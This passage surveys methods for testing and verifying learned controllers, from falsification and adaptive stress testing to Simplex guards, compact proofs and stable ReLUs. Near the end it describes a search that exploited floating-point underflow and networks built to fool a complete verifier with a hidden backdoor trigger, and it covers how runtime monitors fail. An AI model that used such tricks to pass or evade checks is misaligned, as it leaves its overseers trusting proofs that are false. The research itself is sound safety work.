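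The argument has less force outside life-critical work. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that people can claim only fairly modest reliability on scientific grounds. Modest reliability is enough for a warehouse robot that stops when it can't determine what to do. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can sometimes usefully quantify reliability, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Systems that take inputs less often are also easier to test than a digital flight control system, which takes at least ten a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system taking one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet even their strictest target, if each test took a tenth of a second.

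### Steering towards a violation

Random trials spend most of their time on cases that go well. Falsification tools instead use a score called robustness, which measures how far a run stayed from breaking the specification. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds:

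$$\text{robustness} = 120 - \text{highest speed in the first 20 seconds}.$$

A run that peaks at 119.6 scores about 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 scores about −0.2. A negative score means a violation. The tool adjusts the throttle and brake to lower the score.

ARCH-COMP also compares falsification tools. In 2025, random sampling found no violation of three specifications for neural controllers, including one for a controller that runs a steam condenser. It had ten attempts at each specification, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The tool FReaK found a violation in every attempt, after an average of 31, 192 and 45 simulations for the three specifications. FReaK fits a simple model to the runs so far, works out which input brings that model closest to a violation, and tries the input on the real system.

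If random sampling used its full budget, it produced 15,000 clean runs per specification, so at most about one random input in 5,000 leads to a violation. This is compatible with FReaK's success, because violations that are rare among random inputs can still be easy to find. An engineer who reported only the clean runs would therefore mislead readers, even though the figure was correct.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to propose the inputs and gave it the meaning of each signal. Their method matched or beat the best existing tool on 14 of 21 specifications. On one of the three neural specifications, it found a violation in the first simulation of every attempt, but it found none on the other two with 100 simulations per attempt.

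Falsification depends on the score sloping towards the failure. For the toy plant, take the robustness to be $1 - |x'|$. Outside the spike it equals $1 - 0.5|x|$, which is lowest at the two ends of the range. An optimiser that follows this slope moves towards $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and misses the spike at 0.805. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures lie, but evenly spaced tests also missed this spike.

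### The most likely way to fail

A falsifier may return a failure so far-fetched that nobody needs to worry about it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it to test a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. An adversary, itself a product of reinforcement learning, chooses a disturbance $a_i$ at each step and tries to solve

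$$\text{maximise } \prod_i p(a_i) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure},$$

where $p(a_i)$ is the probability of that disturbance. The adversary's reward at each step is $\log p(a_i)$, and it pays a large penalty if the run ends safely.

Julian and colleagues applied this to a small network that steers a taxiing aircraft from one camera picture per second. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre of the taxiway after 20 seconds. They then let the adversary alter the pictures. Choosing a change for every pixel would have been infeasible, so the adversary chose only a size and a direction, and a network verifier calculated the altered picture that moved the rudder command the most.

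With changes of at most 0.028 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the adversary steered the aircraft more than ten metres off the centre in 26 steps. With a limit of 0.027 it found no failure, which doesn't prove that there is none. With a limit of 0.04 it caused a failure in 11 steps, and this sequence was more likely overall than the 26-step one because it needed fewer altered pictures.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial, human-designed planner for self-driving trucks, which uses ranked rules to choose a path and an optimiser to refine it. They added noise to the truck's estimate of the position of a car cutting in front of it. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 simulations, but noise chosen by a trained adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 simulations.

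The adversary chose very unlikely noise, so the 94.6% is not an accident rate. The noise model's limit on sensor error was also assumed rather than measured. Warner and colleagues warn that the adversary tends to find variations on a single pattern. A second method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, produced only nine collisions in 300 simulations, but the noise was more likely and more varied. The study also shows that a designed planner can pass thousands of random tests and still have failures that a directed search finds quickly.

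### Estimating rare failures

A list of failures doesn't reveal how often they will happen. Importance sampling estimates that by drawing dangerous cases too often and correcting for it. If case $x$ has probability density $p(x)$ in real use and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c(x_i),$$

where $c(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

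Suppose an engineer testing the toy controller suspects the area around the spike and draws starts only from 0.80 to 0.81. About 4% of them fail. That interval is 1/200 of the full range, so each failure counts for 0.005, and the estimate is $0.04 \times 0.005 = 0.0002$, or one in 5,000. A thousand tests would contain about 40 failures, whereas a thousand over the full range would probably contain none. But the estimate is correct on average only if the test can draw every case that might fail, so it would miss a second spike at −0.3.

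In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict which starting positions would make a controller fail. One of their controllers, which kept a simulated humanoid upright, failed only about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for the model to learn from those failures. They therefore trained the model on earlier versions of the controller, which had failed more often during training. When they used its predictions to choose starting positions, they found a failure after a median of 33 episodes. For a simulated racing car, the median fell from 1,000 episodes to 5.

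This method gives searched controllers an advantage because a search leaves a long record of worse candidates and their failures, while a designer may have only a few prototypes. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the final controller fails in ways related to the earlier ones. If it has a new weakness, the estimate is still correct on average as long as every starting condition has some chance of being selected, but finding the weakness could take as long as it would with random testing.

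Long runs make the problem harder, because the number of disturbances to choose grows with every step. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) choose each disturbance according to the system's current state, and report more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four test systems. Importance sampling can therefore do better than the $3/n$ limit, but only with good information about where failures occur; without it, finding no failures is weak evidence that the controller is safe.

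### The dispute over neuron coverage

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. Code coverage doesn't help them with a network, which runs the same code for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that a few inputs ran all the code of the networks it tested while activating less than 34% of their neurons. It proposes neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Others added finer versions based on sections of each neuron's range of values or on combinations of neurons.

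One objection is that high coverage can be too easy to reach. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an experiment in which 25 random pictures of handwritten digits, slightly altered, gave full coverage. Another is that coverage doesn't reliably indicate whether tests expose errors. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 pictures and compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial pictures, which are altered to fool the network. The coverage measure was modelled on aviation's condition tests. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial pictures tended to have lower coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion.

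The share of adversarial pictures is a debatable measure of a good test set, since a controller may never encounter such pictures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated some of the earlier work and confirmed that tests guided by coverage find fewer defects than tests guided by gradients. But retraining a network on the gradient-guided tests didn't repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had found, so coverage may help testers find different kinds of failures. Coverage is much less useful for deciding when to stop testing, because nobody can match neurons to requirements the way engineers match branches of code to them.

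### Guards that act while the controller runs

Engineers can block a controller's dangerous actions at run time instead of proving in advance that it never chooses one. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers developed the architecture to try out new controllers on critical systems and now use it with neural networks.

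For the toy plant, let the monitor accept a proposed action $u$ only if $x + u$ lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise use $-0.5x$. At $x = 0.805$, the controller with the spike proposes an action that leads to 1.40. The monitor rejects it, and the safe controller moves the state to about 0.40. The next state stays in range whatever the untrusted controller proposes. The proof takes two lines and does not depend on the size of the untrusted controller.

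In general, engineers have to find a region $R$ of states and prove that the safe controller can keep the system safe indefinitely from any state in $R$. They then have to prove that the monitor switches to the safe controller before the untrusted controller can take the system out of $R$. Both proofs need a model of the plant and limits on the disturbances, sensor error and delay.

A shield is a guard that allows or corrects individual actions. If the plant has a finite model, a program can compute the shield by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks these, then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. The shield permits only actions that lead to unmarked states whatever the environment does.

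Control barrier functions provide a gentler correction for continuous systems. They build on the barrier function $B$, which is at most zero in safe states. At each step, the guard picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$B(x') \le \gamma B(x), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

so the system may approach the boundary only gradually. With $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a state of 0.805 may move no further than about 0.908. The guard reduces the spike's action from about 0.60 to 0.10 instead of handing over to another controller.

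Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that such filters can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Simplex's drawback is that it confines the untrusted controller to the region that engineers have certified for the safe controller, so a cautious proof leaves much of the untrusted controller's ability unused. For mobile robots that follow a path, Jäger and colleagues use several safe controllers and combine their regions while the robot runs. In their tests, the robot stayed safe with deliberately introduced faults and with a learned controller.

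### How guards fail

A guard can fail by acting too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks only every half-second, the car can travel another 10 metres before braking, so the monitor has to switch to braking when the obstacle is 50 metres away. If it switches at 40 metres, only 30 may be left for braking, and the car then hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. If the untrusted controller might also accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between checks, the safe distance grows to about 54 metres.

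Those figures also depend on the plant model. On a wet road where the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at only 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes about 67 metres, and a monitor proved correct for dry roads switches too late. Sometimes no safe action remains. In four of the nine truck collisions that Warner and colleagues' second method found, avoiding the crash eventually required harder braking than the truck could deliver. On average, that point came 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas a warning based on the time to collision came 2.24 seconds before. A guard would have had to act on the earlier warning, and a guard on an aircraft in flight cannot fall back on stopping.

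In the truck example, the noise affected the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, so a guard that used the same estimate would have had the same error. If a controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and its guard misses one mistake in 100,000, multiplying the two gives one accident in a billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli warned about. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by using different algorithms or sensors instead of identical copies, and applies Simplex to perception as well as control.

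A learned guard needs verification just as the controller does. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a guard based on an unverified neural certificate gives no guarantee. Its method checks the certificate while the system runs, but only for states the system could enter in the near future.

### Moving the proof to another component

Critics can fairly object that a guard only moves the proof to another component. Someone still has to find the region $R$, which can be as hard as finding any other certificate. For the taxiing aircraft, the guard also needs a position estimate that doesn't come from the same camera.

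Supporters reply that engineers can design the component that needs the proof. They can choose a simple safe controller, such as $u = -0.5x$, and have a reason for every part of it. This controller doesn't have to perform well, and its proof remains valid when a new search replaces the main controller, as long as the plant and the specification stay the same. The guard also has less to check than a network verifier. Teuber and colleagues had to check a network's actions against a safe envelope in every state, whereas a guard with the same envelope only has to check one action in the current state.

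The reply works for safety but not for usefulness. If a searched controller keeps proposing dangerous actions, the safe controller takes over, and the system may never finish its task. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the safe controller and the monitor responsible for safety, and the untrusted controller responsible for performance. Testing is much better suited to performance than to safety, because a robot that fails to finish one job in 1,000 may be acceptable, and 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support the claim that it fails no more often than that. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats run-time guards as a complement to testing and verification. It proposes that tests help set the monitor's thresholds, and that engineers must still verify the safe controller.

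## Whether internal structure changes the cost of a proof

Flint's argument that search removes what a proof needs depends on the claims that controllers found by search are disordered inside and that this disorder makes proofs longer. People who think a controller's origin is irrelevant can accept both claims, as long as verifiers still finish in a reasonable time. Researchers have tested parts of each claim, mostly on networks that draw pictures or do arithmetic.

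### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT mutated the small networks that had generated them. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. One picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Plotting a single neuron's output at every pixel likewise shows what that neuron contributes.

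Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, started with a network that Picbreeder users had bred to draw a skull. They rewrote it in ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. After 100,000 training steps, the two skulls looked identical.

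In the evolved network, patterns are left-right symmetric from the early layers onward, and separate neurons represent the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the final output, and the 12 layers before it contain a patchwork of patterns that mostly don't resemble a skull.

Changing one weight at a time gave a similar contrast. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened the mouth and another made the skull wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight only distorted the picture.

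A feature can be spread over several neurons, so the trained network might have been orderly in a way that isn't visible in single neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked at combinations of neurons and also changed many weights at once in random directions, but they still found disorder. They also found it in networks that used only ReLUs and in networks trained to reproduce the images of a butterfly and the apple.

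The comparison covers only three pictures, and the evidence is mostly visual. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces disorder, and they expect evolution to produce it too when the search has a single fixed target. They cite an earlier experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards fixed Picbreeder images, without human selection. These networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

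That experiment matters here because Picbreeder was not an undirected search. Its users never saw the wiring, but they chose every parent by eye, changed their goals and were drawn to regular shapes. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before any of them looked like a skull. Human selection therefore produced the orderly networks, while both searches that aimed at a fixed target produced messier ones. None of these networks is a controller, and nobody ran a verifier on them.

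### A measurable effect of order

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) looked for an effect of this order that doesn't depend on how neurons look to a person. They retrained each network on part of its picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first towards a changed version and then back to the original. After 30 rounds, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks suffered the least damage in four tasks. In another task, the change was an X painted across one side of the skull. This change didn't fit the evolved network's structure, and all the networks deteriorated badly.

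Size doesn't explain the difference. Networks trained by gradient descent did worse when they had the evolved network's layout, and the evolved networks did worse after Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons. Gradient descent produced more robust networks, with less damage in three of the four tasks, when the training score rewarded them for grouping pixels internally as the evolved network did.

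Lehman and Stanley also built a network by hand for the function

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Researchers compared a hand-built network with trained networks of the same layout, four layers of 20 ReLUs. Using only positive values of $x$, each network learned a shallower slope and then relearned the original one, 20 times. The hand-built network kept its outputs for negative $x$ much better than the trained networks did, provided that the slope changed in small steps.

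The hand-built network also shows how order could help a verifier. As $x$ goes from −1 to 1, only two of its 80 ReLUs ever switch between on and off. The others receive either a constant zero or a sum that is never negative, so a verifier has at most four on-off combinations to consider. Nothing in gradient descent favors networks with so few switching ReLUs, but Lehman and Stanley didn't count how many switch in the trained networks.

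### Charging a search for connections

A search can also produce order without a person choosing the parents. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image had certain patterns on both the left and the right. The networks were tangled when selected only for correct answers, but evolved into modules, often one for each side, when also selected for fewer connections.

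Adding one simple term to the score was enough to make the search produce modules, even though nobody specified what the modules should be. Search therefore need not produce disorder, although disorder may be common when nobody selects against it.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether modularity makes proof easier. Eight on-off pixels have only 256 combinations, so anyone can verify the tangled networks as easily as the modular ones by trying every combination. In larger networks, fewer connections should help a verifier directly, because each neuron then depends on fewer others.

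### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

The best evidence that structure shortens proofs comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible lists.

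The researchers first worked out how the networks do this. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each item in a list affects the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies whatever gets the most attention.

They turned this explanation into 102 methods of proving a lower limit on a network's accuracy. The most direct method ignores the explanation and tries all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, lists. Others use more of the explanation and need less computation:

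| Method of proof | Estimated arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without correcting for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The method with three numbers relies on a theorem that this type of network is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists. Each simpler list contains only the largest number, the last number and one other number from the original, so the researchers never have to consider four different numbers together. They also calculate the effect of each part of the network once and reuse it, which helps make the proof about four million times shorter.

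Checking only two numbers at a time requires worst-case assumptions about the rest, and these loosen the result. Part of the looseness comes from the same error that gave the toy plant a range of −1.5 to 1.5, when a crude verifier treated $x$ and $u$ as unrelated. Suppose that a proof needs the smallest value of

$$f(x, y) + g(y, z).$$

Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately may use a different value of $y$ for each. If $f = y$ and $g = -y$, with $y$ between −1 and 1, the separate minimums add up to −2, although $f + g$ is always 0. Gross and colleagues averaged $g$ over $z$ and moved that average into $f$, so that most of the effect of $y$ was in $f$. This raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

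Proofs of the same type also tended to give better limits when the network closely matched the explanation. These networks all came from gradient descent, so a search can produce a network that has an accurate description without supplying that description. People had to find it, and the operation counts in the table don't include their work.

### Small errors without a pattern

The researchers' explanation leaves out small effects that they couldn't account for. In practice these effects largely cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this. Ten errors of 0.05 each, with random signs, typically add up to about 0.16. Without any information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 0.5.

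The problem gets worse when errors pass through several parts of a network. Gross and colleagues replaced three of the network's matrices with simpler versions. Each replacement was close to the original, but the proof had to allow for the worst combination of their errors, which was so much larger than the actual error that the proof became useless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but that made the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

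This is the clearest support for Flint's argument as applied to proofs. Disorder too small to affect the network's behaviour can still make a proof longer or weaker, and a search that scores only behaviour does not favour networks without it.

A proof of 95.3% accuracy also doesn't establish safety, because the network might still fail on up to 4.7% of lists, and the proof doesn't identify them all. Even 99.92% accuracy would be a failure for a controller that must never leave its bounds. Some of the saving therefore comes from proving less, and nobody knows how much would remain if the proof had to cover every input.

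### Later attempts at compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the same idea to networks with one layer of ReLUs. In their main task, the network received two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to predict the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of how this type of network works.

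Neither of the earlier explanations produced a useful proof. With a more complete explanation, Wu and colleagues proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, about three times faster than by trying all 14,400 pairs. Their program has to give a valid limit even if the explanation is false, although the resulting proof may be useless. Engineers could likewise use descriptions of a controller's parts as hints without having to trust them.

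The saving was much smaller than in the experiment with four numbers, and more than half of the networks fell short of 95%. All of them had learned the same task through the same training procedure, so a network's origin did not reliably predict whether this proof would work on it.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers on a circle, as a clock does. It gives a formal proof of how a layer of ReLUs does this by approximating an integral as a sum of many small pieces. According to Wu and colleagues, the same work bounds the network's error in linear time, that is, in time proportional to the size of the problem. This is encouraging because a reduction in computation that grows with the size of the problem matters more than a fixed factor of three.

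*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations, and adds that useful limits generally require an explanation of how the network works. The second claim is plausible for accuracy over a huge set of inputs, but it is too broad for verification in general, since α,β-CROWN proves properties of networks without an explanation of how they work.

### Neurons that never switch

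Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN benefit from a simpler kind of structure, stable ReLUs. A ReLU is stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input the property covers. Each stable ReLU halves the number of on-off combinations a verifier may have to consider. If 260 of a network's 300 ReLUs are stable, the number falls from $2^{300}$ to $2^{40}$.

Training can make neurons more stable. In 2019, Kai Xiao and colleagues trained image classifiers with two changes meant to make verification easier. One pushed more weights to zero, which alone made some previously impractical verification problems practical. The other rewarded stable ReLUs, which made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

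A verifier can also find stable neurons in a network that wasn't trained to have them. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, an extension of the verifier NeuralSAT. Once VeriStable assumes that one ReLU is on, it checks whether others can still switch, and if they can't, it skips the cases in which they would. It can also work on several cases in parallel, and restart with a different order of splits while keeping the impossible combinations it has already found.

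Duong and colleagues tested these features on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem:

| Features in use | Problems solved, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| None (NeuralSAT) | 4 |
| Stability | 6 |
| Parallel search | 14 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| Parallel search and stability | 38 |
| All three | 48 |

The 51 problems leave out 39 that no tool in the study could solve, so the last row makes VeriStable look more powerful than it is, but the rows can still be compared with each other. Looking for stable neurons let VeriStable solve only two more problems when it worked on one case at a time, but 24 more when it worked on many at once. Every row used the same networks, so how much their structure helped depended on what else the verifier could do.

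A stable neuron doesn't need to have a meaning. The toy controller from earlier can be written in two ways that give the same action for every $x$ from −1 to 1:

$$u = -0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad u = 0.5 - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x + 1).$$

The formula on the left is easier to explain than the one on the right, but slightly harder to verify. One of its ReLUs pushes positive states down and the other pushes negative states up, and both switch at zero. The formula on the right looks odd, but its only ReLU is always on because $x + 1$ is never negative in this range. A verifier can therefore replace that ReLU with $x + 1$ and get $x' = 0.5x$ without splitting into cases.

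### What helps a SAT solver

Logic researchers have long studied how structure that people can read differs from structure that helps solvers. SAT solvers often settle industrial formulas, which come from hardware and software design, with hundreds of thousands of variables. Yet they can fail to prove that a random formula with several hundred variables has no solution if its ratio of clauses to variables is in the most difficult range. Something about the industrial formulas must make them easier to solve.

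One candidate resembles the division into parts that Flint recommends. In 2012, Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy reported that industrial formulas, unlike random ones, tend to divide into communities, which are groups of variables that share clauses mostly with each other. In later experiments, solvers tended to be faster on formulas with clearer communities.

But in 2016, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved that formulas with strong communities can require exponentially long proofs of the kind that modern solvers produce. To see why, suppose we put one small, very hard formula next to hundreds of easy ones that share no variables with it. The combined formula is extremely modular, but the solver still has to deal with the hard part.

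Another candidate is a backdoor, a small set of variables that makes the rest of the formula easy to solve once they have values. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman found in 2003 that some practical formulas with thousands of variables had backdoors of a few dozen variables or fewer. A solver given a backdoor of 12 variables would have at most $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations to try. The two ReLUs that switch in the hand-built network for $|x|$ play the same role, since everything else is linear once a verifier has fixed them.

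The variables in a backdoor don't have to mean anything to a person. Some designs that people understand well, such as the two multipliers built on different principles and the networks that encode Boolean formulas, are still hard for solvers.

Duong and colleagues borrowed restarts from SAT solvers because, they say, the clauses from their network problems share important characteristics with industrial formulas. Restarts raised the number of solved problems from 38 to 48, but the researchers didn't measure how closely the clauses resemble industrial formulas. Random formulas aren't a good model of searched networks either, because a search selects networks for their behaviour. Randomly generated networks also aren't necessarily hard to verify, since α,β-CROWN solved every competition problem about them.

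### How far the evidence reaches

There is strong evidence that internal structure changes how much work a proof takes. Two networks can compute the same function but take very different amounts of work to verify, and training for stability or sparsity reduces that work. The evidence that search with a fixed target usually produces disorder is weaker because it rests largely on a few pictures. The claim that this disorder makes searched controllers harder to verify than designed ones combines these two findings, and none of the studies tested it directly.

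The existing evidence also gives little reason to think a proof needs structure that a person can describe. Descriptions helped greatly in the experiment with four numbers, where the aim was to prove something about millions of inputs at once. But for the properties in verification competitions, stable neurons and few connections help whether or not anyone can say what the neurons do.

Jain and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether a controller's internal structure affects how hard it is to verify. They compared searches with and without certificate checks, but every design had the same form, so internal disorder could not have caused the difference in results.

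### An experiment that would test the claim directly

A direct test would compare evolved, gradient-trained and hand-built controllers that behave almost identically. The method Kumar and colleagues used for pictures would work here too. An engineer could write a ReLU network by hand for a simple plant, such as a pendulum with two state variables. Evolution and gradient descent would then each fit networks of the same layout to the hand-written network's outputs, scoring them only on behaviour.

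The networks wouldn't match exactly, so the specification would need some slack. In the toy plant, if every network's output stays within 0.1 of $-0.5x$, the next state is at most 0.6 in size, so every network meets the requirement to keep the state between −1 and 1. Any difference in verification time would then come from how hard the proof is, not from some networks being unsafe.

Showing that a network stays within 0.1 everywhere is itself a verification problem. The experimenters could allow days for this preliminary check and then set a limit of minutes for the comparison. Dropping the networks whose preliminary check never finished would remove the hardest cases and bias the result, so the experimenters would have to report those networks separately.

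The experiment also needs to control for network size. Lehman and Stanley found that gradient descent couldn't learn $|x|$ in networks as small as the working part of the hand-built one. Giving every network 80 ReLUs would leave most of the hand-built network's neurons idle, while using the size that suits each method would mix the effects of disorder with those of size. The experimenters could run both comparisons, then a third after removing unnecessary neurons from the searched networks.

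The experimenters would need dozens of networks from each method, because Wu and colleagues found large differences between networks from the same training procedure. They would also need several verifiers, in case one tool's splitting rules work better on gradient-trained networks. To check whether the test can detect a difference in structure at all, they could include versions of the hand-built network that ReluSplitter has made harder to verify.

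For each network, the experimenters would record the verification time, the number of splits, the number of ReLUs that switch and the number of connections. Searched networks might take longer to verify overall, but no longer than hand-built ones with the same number of switching ReLUs and connections. In that case, engineers could ignore a controller's origin and measure its weights. If searched networks still took longer than these matched hand-built ones, the search would be leaving some other kind of disorder not captured by these measurements.

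Two additions would test Flint's argument more specifically. The first is to give the verifier contracts for the parts of the hand-built network and see whether it finishes sooner than with the weights alone. The second is to repeat everything with larger networks and more state variables. Searched and designed controllers might take equally long to verify with 80 neurons but differ greatly with 8,000, as merge sort and a tangled sorting network do on long lists.

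## Whether the proved model matches the machine that runs

The second disagreement between the four views is whether search widens the gap between the mathematical model that a proof covers and the machine that runs the controller. A designer usually works from the model, so the model tends to include whatever the controller relies on. But a search keeps candidates that score well in the system where it tests them, even if they rely on effects that nobody wrote into the model.

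How a proof can miss a fault in the running machine depends on where the search tested its candidates. A winner chosen by tests on the real machine, as Thompson's circuits were, works there, but the model may describe it wrongly. If the tests ran in a simulator, the machine may fail even when the model describes the winner perfectly.

Suppose the toy plant's actuator is 10% stronger than engineers think, so that $x' = x + gu$ with $g = 1.1$ instead of 1. Under the law $u = -kx$, the next state is $(1 - gk)x$. A simulator that uses $g = 1$ gives $k = 0.5$ and $k = 1.9$ the same perfect score, and an engineer can prove both safe for that model. On the real machine, $k = 0.5$ gives $0.45x$, so the error shrinks. But $k = 1.9$ gives $-1.09x$, so any error grows by 9% per step until the state leaves its range.

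### A linear network that wasn't linear

Computers usually approximate real numbers by floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and a limited range. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, the smallest positive number with full precision is $m = 2^{-126}$, or about $10^{-38}$. Some software replaces anything smaller with zero, an effect called underflow. The order of addition then matters:

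$$(2.5m - 1.6m) + m = 0 + m = m, \qquad 2.5m + (-1.6m + m) = 2.5m + 0 = 2.5m.$$

The correct answer is $1.9m$.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a search that exploited this error. The network had three layers of weighted sums and no ReLUs or other nonlinearities. In exact arithmetic, three such layers are equivalent to one. But the program divided the signals by $2^{125}$, so any sum smaller than one half fell below $m$ and became zero, which in effect gave each hidden neuron a threshold.

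The task was to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary gradient training reached 94% accuracy on the training digits and 92% on new ones, while evolution strategies reached over 99% and 96.7% with the same network. Gradient training calculates its steps from the formula, which doesn't contain the thresholds. Evolution strategies use only the score from running the network, so they can exploit anything that affects that score.

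A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would merge the three layers into one and analyse a network that behaves differently from the one that runs. If 92% is about the best a linear network can do on new digits, the two networks must disagree on nearly 5% of them. The researchers chose the scaling to make this possible, so the experiment is evidence that a search can use rounding errors when they are available, but not of how often that happens by accident.

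### Proofs that rounding breaks

Many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic round their own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that contradict a finished proof. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to prove that no small change to a picture would change a network's answer. They darkened each picture until MIPVerify could only just prove this, and used it to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer. Then they added random noise of up to two ten-millionths per pixel, keeping any noise that brought the network closer to a different answer.

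One experiment used 64 pictures, half of them handwritten digits and half small colour photographs, and five standard routines for running the same network. Of the 320 combinations of picture and routine, 82 contradicted the proof. A fast routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these, and the other four accounted for between 8 and 18 each. So whether a proof held could depend on which routine ran the network.

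Jia and Rinard chose pictures that lay almost exactly on the boundary between two answers. CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. Many controllers also have a margin. For example, the toy rule $u = -0.5x$ still keeps the next state within 0.501 if rounding changes $u$ by at most 0.001.

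That reasoning fails if the rounding error is large. In 64-bit arithmetic, $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right. Now take the controller

$$u = -0.5x + 2\left[\left((x + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}\right) - x\right].$$

In exact arithmetic the bracket is always zero, so a verifier can prove that $x' = 0.5x$. On the computer, $x$ is lost to rounding when it is added to $10^{20}$, so the bracket evaluates to $-x$. The controller therefore applies $u = -2.5x$, and the state overshoots zero by more at every step.

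Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built neural networks on this principle. They ran MIPVerify with three solvers, and for every setting of their basic network it wrongly reported that no input could change the answer. They could also attach such a network to a normal one as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the verifier misses. Very small changes to the weights stopped this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

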